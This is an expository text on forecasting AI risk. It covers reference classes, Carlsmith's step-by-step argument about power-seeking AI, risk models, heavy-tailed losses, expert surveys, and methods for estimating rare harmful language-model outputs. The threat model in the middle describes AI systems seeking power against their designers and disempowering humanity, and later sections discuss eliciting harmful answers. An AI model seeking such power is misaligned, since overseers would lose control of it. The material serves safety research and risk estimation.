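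The estimate in the first row varies by a factor of about 450, depending on which species count as relevant cases. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the rate is 50%. But there are eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Averaging over all 450 or so primate species gives 0.11%.

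No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the second row needs something like Laplace's rule of succession. Freitas-Groff used a version that adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record, instead of one of each. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes an extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). After ten such inventions, this gives 4.5%, while Laplace's original rule gives 8.3%. Both figures depend almost entirely on the imaginary cases. The lack of extinctions in the record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record one.

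Freitas-Groff's estimates of the probability that AGI causes extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were interpreted and combined. With the same weights, the arithmetic mean of the fifty-year estimates is about 4%, while the geometric mean is about 0.03%. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control was much higher, from 5% to 60%. On these comparisons, people are more likely to lose a large part of their control over the world than to die out.

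Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or a low number. He gave most weight to the species and the known threats, the rows with the highest and lowest averages.

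A range this wide is a poor forecast, but it is useful for checking other estimates. An estimate of one in a billion, or of 90%, falls well outside it and needs a specific argument to support it.

### Multiplying the steps

The best-known specific argument is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report first made public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that plan, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and military strategy. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each step of the argument, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

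| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way, and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
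| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual steps are enough to do this. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points makes the product 12%, and lowering each by ten makes it 1.8%. No single step accounts for most of the doubt. Someone who is now sure that such systems will be feasible well before 2070 can set the first step to 100%, but this only raises the product to about 8%.

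The main objection to this method is that long chains of steps make the estimate too low. People are reluctant to say 98% even when they should, and these underestimates compound when multiplied. If each of six steps has a 90% chance, the product is 53%. A forecaster who cautiously gives each step 80% gets 26%, and one who splits the same argument into twelve steps and gives each 80% gets 7%. The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument and treats an AI's awareness of whether it is in training or in use as a separate claim.

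Carlsmith also worries that people may not fully imagine what they would learn if the earlier steps happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the usual precautions have failed, so the fifth step should be more likely than it seems today. But the earlier steps could also make the fifth less likely. Carlsmith points out that severe accidents provoke recalls, laws and even bans, and that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States. A trillion-dollar disaster might finally persuade governments to act.

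One reply to the objection is to check the answer with a shorter chain. Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he chose both sets of numbers and already knew the first result. Another reply is that leaving out the steps introduces the opposite error. A detailed story can feel likely even though each added detail makes it less likely, and writing out the steps makes this harder to overlook. The sceptics in the 2023 study would add that a many-step argument can fail at any step, including steps its author did not notice.

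The product also covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out, for example, people who deliberately use AI to build weapons. Even if all six probabilities were right, the total risk from AI would be higher than 5%.

### Risk models with little data

Engineers have multiplied probabilities in this way for decades. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, broke a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined them. The method works well when engineers can list in advance every way a system's parts can fail. Researchers are now trying to build similar models for AI, mostly of narrower disasters such as a cyberattack in which an AI does part of the attackers' work.

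Much of the data forecasters need does not exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what is missing. Benchmarks can show that an AI is able to do something, but they are a poor guide to how often people will use it to do harm. Incident records are incomplete and rarely show what the AI contributed. The problem will get worse once most attackers use AI, because researchers will no longer be able to observe how often attacks succeed without it and so will have no baseline for measuring the difference AI makes.

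Experts can fill some of the gaps, but consulting them properly takes time, money and a skilled facilitator. They also struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining expert judgement with random simulations like those forecasters use for dates. This is a good way to see how uncertainty about each step affects the final estimate, but it can't supply knowledge the experts lacked. The paper also warns that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

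Dependence between steps also makes the probability harder to estimate. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can lead to a large error. Suppose a company has two filters, each of which misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If the filters fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. But if the same trick often fools both, so that the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, 1 in 200 gets through, which is 50 times as many. Attackers can also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign in which the first 100 failed attempts help the attacker design the next one. A model that gives every attempt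 the same odds, regardless of earlier failures, will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

### Scenarios nobody has imagined

A risk model can include only the disasters its builders have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on observed events alone make the mistake Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

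The proposal is to move disasters from the unimagined group into the imagined one as a matter of routine, and to put numbers on them:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall figure for that kind of risk.
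5. It publishes the story and the revised figure.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats.

The model for this is an existing American exercise. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, officials asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, although no such attack had ever happened. They specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

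Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently. That seems wise, because someone who has written a vivid story is badly placed to judge how likely it is. They also expect the process to calm exaggerated fears, since underwriters can give an implausible story a very low probability once the storytellers have written it down in full.

A scenario as detailed as a bomb at a particular street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so it is useful only if it represents a whole group of similar attacks. Forecasters have to decide how large each group is and make sure that no two groups overlap, or the total will count some disasters twice.

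Even a careful sum of scenario probabilities leaves out the scenarios nobody has imagined. How the total grows as scenarios are added may hint at how much is missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first ten scenarios add up to a 2% chance of disaster per decade. If the next ten add only 0.1 percentage points, there may be few serious possibilities left, or the forecasters may just be running out of ideas. If the next ten add another 2 points, a large part of the risk probably still lies outside the list.

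### Allowing for a flawed argument

Sometimes the calculation itself is mistaken. Suppose a safety report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Their correction is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

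With the same two assumptions, the correction matters only when the calculated risk is very small.

| Calculated risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 9.99% |

The chance that an argument has a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1% to 2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though such errors can kill. An argument can fail in its arithmetic, in its model of the situation or in the theory behind the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of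 lithium, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

Particle physics is a closer parallel to AI, because some people feared that a new collider might destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

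The analysis was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

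Using several independent arguments for the same conclusion lowers the chance that all of them are flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists used this approach to assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate, that stable ones would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous and probably could not, and that if such black holes were dangerous anyway, those produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars.

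Doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the corrected risk would be 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. The correction does not rule out all tiny probabilities. People can reliably calculate the odds of winning a lottery, for example, because they know exactly how the draw works.

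The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. One candidate is the estimate the forecaster would have made without the argument, such as one from a reference class. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 is one in a million, but accepts a 10% chance that the argument is wrong. If P(X|not A) is 1 in 10,000, the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range, the corrected risk is about 11 in a million. If it is about 4%, his arithmetic mean, the corrected risk is about 0.4%, or 4,000 times the original figure. The same correction applies to people who are almost certain of disaster. A forecaster who gives extinction a 99.9% chance, but accepts the same 10% chance of being wrong and uses 4% for P(X|not A), should lower the estimate to about 90%.

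## Estimating how large the consequences could be

Forecasters can estimate the effects of AI separately from its timing by making conditional forecasts that assume a certain level of progress.

### Economic forecasts that assume fast progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

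Participants read three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone was using it. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

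The table shows each group's median forecasts for the United States, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. "AI experts" combines the two groups that work on AI. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, which was 62.6% of adults at the start of 2025.

| | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | If progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
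| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists estimated that rapid AI progress would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than in their overall forecast and leave the richest tenth of households with 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023. The share of people in the labour force would fall by 7 percentage points from its level in early 2026. The economists expected a fall of 2.8 points even with slow progress, mostly because the population is ageing, so Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

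These would be large changes, but the country has had similar ones before. Its economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. The median forecast in every group was far below the roughly 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

The economists thought moderate or rapid AI progress more likely than not, but their overall growth forecast is close to the recent trend because they expected even very capable AI to have modest effects. For growth up to 2030, their median forecasts were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios. Weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3%, or about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. If they had expected growth of 30% in the rapid scenario, the result would have been about 6%.

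Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. The historical comparison is reasonable for the slow scenario but weaker for the rapid one. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but AI in the rapid scenario could do much of the work of installing itself.

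Disagreement among the economists was also mostly about effects. Karger and colleagues attributed about 84% of the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts to each economist's own uncertainty, 16% to disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario was likely. This contradicts Cunningham's (2025) argument that people disagree about the economic effects of AI mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But the scenarios were broad. One economist may have imagined AI that barely qualified as rapid while another imagined AI far beyond that threshold, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects.

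The survey has other limitations. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. Its pages displayed past data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards the historical trend. Conditional forecasts also don't isolate the effect of AI progress, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways. The survey closed before most of the AI advances of 2026, so the 14% for rapid progress is probably out of date. The conditional forecasts may be less outdated, because LEAP's panelists gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in February 2026 but made much the same economic forecasts.

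When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts, they capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the result. The cap is sensible for summarising a panel's opinions, but extreme cases may account for most of the total in an estimate of possible harm.

### How a heavy tail changes the average

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Once a loss has passed a threshold K, the chance that it also exceeds some larger amount x is

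(K/x)^α

The number α, called the *tail index*, determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α is 2, a loss above the threshold has a 1% chance of exceeding ten times the threshold. If α is 1.1, the chance is 8%.

The average loss among those that pass K is K itself plus the average amount by which they exceed it. Adding up the chances (K/x)^α for every x above K gives that excess as K/(α − 1), so the average is

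K + K/(α − 1) = αK/(α − 1)

Suppose two forecasters both see a 5% chance of an AI accident that costs more than $100 billion. The first thinks the Pareto tail exponent α is 2, which makes the average loss in such an accident $200 billion. The second thinks α is 1.1, which makes the average $1.1 trillion. Multiplying these averages by 5% gives expected losses of $10 billion and $55 billion. If asked whether an accident will cost more than $100 billion, both forecasters would give the same probability and receive the same score.

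If α is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit, so there is no finite average. The average of past losses from such a distribution never settles, because sooner or later a new disaster is large enough to pull it up again. Real losses do have a ceiling, since no disaster can kill more than the roughly 8 billion people alive. The next table shows how this ceiling affects the average for disasters that kill at least a million people.

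| α | Chance that the toll exceeds 1 billion | Average toll with no ceiling | Average toll with a ceiling of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 2 million | 2 million |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 11 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | not finite | 10 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | not finite | 178 million |

The ceiling makes every average finite but hardly easier to estimate. When α is 0.5, the average is 178 times the threshold, and most of it comes from disasters that kill more than a billion people.

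### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb and two co-authors argued in 2022 that forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for risks with heavy tails, and called using them for this purpose a "masquerade". They were criticising the research programme of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which identified the first superforecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers defended the programme in *False Dichotomy Alert*, and Taleb, Richman and colleagues replied in *The Probability Conflation* (2023).

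Taleb's side distinguishes the probability of passing a threshold from the *exposure* beyond it, which is that probability multiplied by the average loss when the threshold is passed. Exposure can be enormous, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that last year there was a 10% chance of a loss above $100 billion, with a tail exponent (α) of 2. This year accidents are rarer but more extreme, with a 5% chance and an α of 1.1. A forecaster who correctly lowers the probability will seem to be reporting good news, even though the expected loss from such accidents has risen from $20 billion to $55 billion.

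The 2023 reply adds that a small error in a probability can produce a very large error in the size of the disaster to prepare for. Suppose a government wants to prepare for a loss that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, and forecasters put that loss at $100 billion. If the true chance of exceeding $100 billion is 2%, the right figure is $141 billion with an α of 2, but $400 billion with an α of 0.5. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for both pandemics and wars. They want risk managers to study the whole distribution, especially the shape of its tail, and doubt that refining the probability of a conflict from 15% to 17% would help anyone make a decision.

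Tetlock and colleagues answer that their programme was meant to give the US intelligence community better probabilities on questions that would resolve soon, and never tried to describe tails. The organisers chose questions they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. The team considers its programme and Taleb's complementary, and illustrates this with an alarm that can miss real threats or go off for no reason. Using rough figures for forecasters' skill, they calculate that an alarm that catches half of all real threats would also go off in 16% of harmless cases if superforecasters ran it, and in 31% if ordinary forecasters did. Catching 99% of threats would raise those rates to 90% and 96%. Tetlock's programme tries to improve this trade-off, while Taleb's is about how many false alarms a society should accept when a missed threat could ruin it.

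They also argue that precaution requires estimating probabilities. People can imagine ways that genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the world, and a government that guarded against every such scenario would have to ban almost everything. Choosing which scenarios to take seriously requires judging their likelihood. But they concede that nobody had tested whether superforecasters can estimate the probabilities of extreme events, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect superforecasters' methods to help less as events get rarer.

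Taleb's side is right that one yes-or-no forecast can't determine the exposure, but it does estimate the probability, which is one of the two numbers that the exposure depends on. Several forecasts with different thresholds also give information about the tail. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the superforecasters' medians for AI by 2100 were 2.13% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for extinction. The second event is about ten times as large as the first and 5.6 times less likely. In a Pareto distribution, a tenfold increase in size makes an event 10^α times less likely, so these two medians imply an α of about 0.75.

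The same calculation shows why the weakness that Tetlock's side concedes is serious. Nobody has shown that superforecasters can tell a 0.38% risk from a 0.038% one, yet replacing the first figure with the second raises α from 0.75 to 1.75. With an α of 1.75, the average disaster above the lower threshold would be 2.3 times the threshold, but with an α of 0.75 the average is infinite unless disaster size has a maximum.

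Taleb's preferred method has a different problem when applied to AI, which has caused no catastrophes from which to estimate α. Statisticians can fit a tail to wars and pandemics because many have been recorded. For AI, an analyst can borrow α from wars or pandemics, which is a choice of reference class, or derive it from people's judgements, as above, but either value is a guess. Calculating the expected loss for several values of α is still better than leaving out the tail, which amounts to assuming that no disaster will be much worse than the threshold.

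### A one-in-ten chance in 18 domains

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk would be over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic. A *catastrophic* outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

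If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 21.0% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

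The threshold is lower than those in most forecasts of catastrophe. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of 1% of annual US output, so a bad recession caused by AI could easily qualify. The 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 800 times as many deaths as this one. The top level also has no upper limit, so the answers don't indicate how far the harm might exceed the threshold.

Combining separate risk estimates is a useful test of whether they are consistent. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If either all of them cause a catastrophe or none does, the chance is 10%. In both cases, the expected number of risks that cause a catastrophe is 18 × 0.1, or 1.8.

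The risks in the 18 domains probably overlap in part. Independence would make an AI catastrophe by 2030 very likely, and complete overlap would mean that a disaster in one domain always came with disasters in the 17 others, both of which are hard to believe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI goes badly in general, in which case each domain has a 40% risk, and that otherwise each domain has a 2.5% risk. Each domain's overall risk is still 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 49%.

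Saeri and colleagues note that they did not ask about the combined probability and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, if competition between AI developers, one of the 24 risks, led a company to release a model that criminals used in a devastating cyberattack, the event could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The combined probability should be at least as high as the largest single one, so if the experts' figures are right, it is at least 21.5%.

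The experts may also have set the individual figures too high. They specialise in AI risk, some volunteered for the study, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. Because the figures are means, a few very high answers can raise them considerably. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Anyone repeating the study could also ask each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any cause on the list. An expert who gave 10% to each of 18 risks but only 15% to this question would have to explain why the risks overlap so much, or lower some of the individual estimates.

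### Failures too rare to see in testing

Forecasters have data on the failures of AI models already in use, because a developer can run a model thousands of times before releasing it. Forecasting is still difficult because people will then use the model many millions of times.

Suppose a model passes all 10,000 of its tests. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of passing them all would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore rule out rates above 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 3 in 10,000, the model would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses. To show by testing alone that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

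Whether 30,000 failures would be a disaster depends on how much harm each one does. If each costs a user $100, the total is a fairly predictable $3 million. If one of them could help somebody build a weapon, the total harm would depend almost entirely on whether that failure led to a weapon.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to learn more from tests in which nothing went wrong. A model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt its *elicitation probability*. They measure this for every test prompt and use these measurements to forecast how high it will be for the worst of the many more prompts that users will send.

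The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of only three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, and proceed as follows:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
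2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as a one-in-1,000 prompt and the tenth highest as a one-in-100 prompt.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer prompts.
5. Convert the scores on the line back into probabilities.

Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a one-in-10,000 chance. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity then multiplies the logarithm of that chance, p, by two-thirds.

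| Worst prompt among | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, but an attacker who found the worst of 100,000 prompts could expect to succeed after about 60 tries. Small risks also add up across prompts. If 100,000 prompts each had a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 86%.

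Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's models of the time, with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Some misses were much larger, which raised the average error across all settings to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

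These tests extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while a popular model receives billions of prompts. The test prompts and the "deployment" prompts also came from the same source. Real users differ from testers, and attackers change their prompts when they learn what works.

### What newer studies add

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines the method's sources of error. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true tail is curved instead of straight, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most dangerous error occurs when users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about 100. A line fitted to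 the test results could not predict them, because the test included no prompts of that kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real prompts from chatbot users that had been marked as toxic, and measured the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This is a serious concern because Jones and colleagues had found that underestimates were the less common error. One likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance with the same instructions, whereas real users' prompts vary much more.

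Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, by training it so that its worst results fall on the line the forecast extrapolates. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum have trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

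Another approach is to make failures common enough to count. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model so that it produces the unwanted output more often, then correct for the alteration, a technique called *importance sampling*. Suppose the output has a one-in-a-billion chance in the original model and a one-in-a-thousand chance in the altered one. Each time the altered model produces it, the researchers count it as one-millionth of an event. If it appears twice in 2,000 runs, they estimate its original probability as 2 × 0.000001 / 2,000, or one in a billion. The original model would almost certainly not produce the output at all in 2,000 runs.

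The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, even counting the computation needed to alter the model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The method can still fail badly if the altered model produces only some versions of the unwanted output, because the estimate then leaves out the rest. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar technique that steers a model's internal activity instead of changing its weights. This technique can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

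Both techniques estimate how often one prompt leads to a bad answer, but not how often users will send such prompts. They also require access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies. It breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the chance of an extremely long reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Each stage starts from the prompts that passed the previous one, so the search doesn't waste runs on ordinary prompts. With as few as 200 runs, the method estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies that waste computing power.

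The best estimation method can depend on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on very small models. A method that tends to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalised heavily, while a less biased method often did better when both errors were penalised about equally. A developer checking for catastrophic failures has reason to prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

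All these rates also depend on which prompts the researchers use. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs by turning random numbers into strings of words, and they warn that their results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often a failure will happen in real use. A developer could sample real prompts instead, but those would come from past users, and a new model attracts new uses and attacks.

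## Scoring forecasts of events that seldom or never happen

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a grade. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define the two most common ones for yes-or-no questions. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − y)²

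logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

The best possible Brier and logarithmic scores are both 0. The worst Brier score is 1, and the logarithmic score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a logarithmic score of −0.36. Some studies double the Brier score, so figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same scale.

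Both rules are *proper*, meaning forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Simpler scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, someone who believed in a 1% chance would expect a penalty of 0.0198 for saying 1% and 0.01 for saying 0%. Counting correct calls has the same fault. In 1884 John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported remarkable success in predicting tornadoes. But tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98% of the time.

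### A tenfold error that hardly shows

Suppose each event in a set of questions has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. On average, a wrong probability adds the square of its distance from the true one to the Brier score, so the second forecaster's penalty is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 per question. Saying 51% for a fair coin adds a larger penalty, 0.0001, although an official preparing for disasters would care far more about the tenfold underestimate.

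Average Brier scores, where lower is better, can rank a forecaster who predicts rare events perfectly below one who knows only how often they occur. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. Another who predicts 5% for every rare event, but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1.

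On the logarithmic score, the forecaster who says 0.1% loses an average of

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014

per question, which is 70 times the cost of saying 51% for a fair coin. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scores for tiny probabilities partly for this reason. The rule is also merciless towards false certainty. A forecaster who says 0% before an event that happens scores minus infinity and can never recover, while on the Brier score the loss is only 1.

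Even so, evidence builds up slowly. A lead of 3.0 on the logarithmic score corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, because ln 20 is 3.0. At 0.014 per question, reaching that lead takes an average of 213 independent questions, though the result for any particular set of 213 could be quite different.

| Events among 213 questions | Chance | Odds from the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 7 to 1 for the forecaster who said 0.1% |
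| One | 25% | 1.5 to 1 for the one who said 1% |
| Two | 27% | 15 to 1 for the one who said 1% |
| Three | 19% | 150 to 1 for the one who said 1% |

Mistakes in judging outcomes make this harder still. Paleka and colleagues cite a dataset in which an automated judge resolved 1% to 5% of questions incorrectly. If 1% of answers are wrong at random, an event with a true chance of 0.1% will appear to happen 1.1% of the time, and one with a chance of 0.01% will appear to happen 1.0% of the time. Forecasters would then get their best logarithmic scores by predicting about 1% for both.

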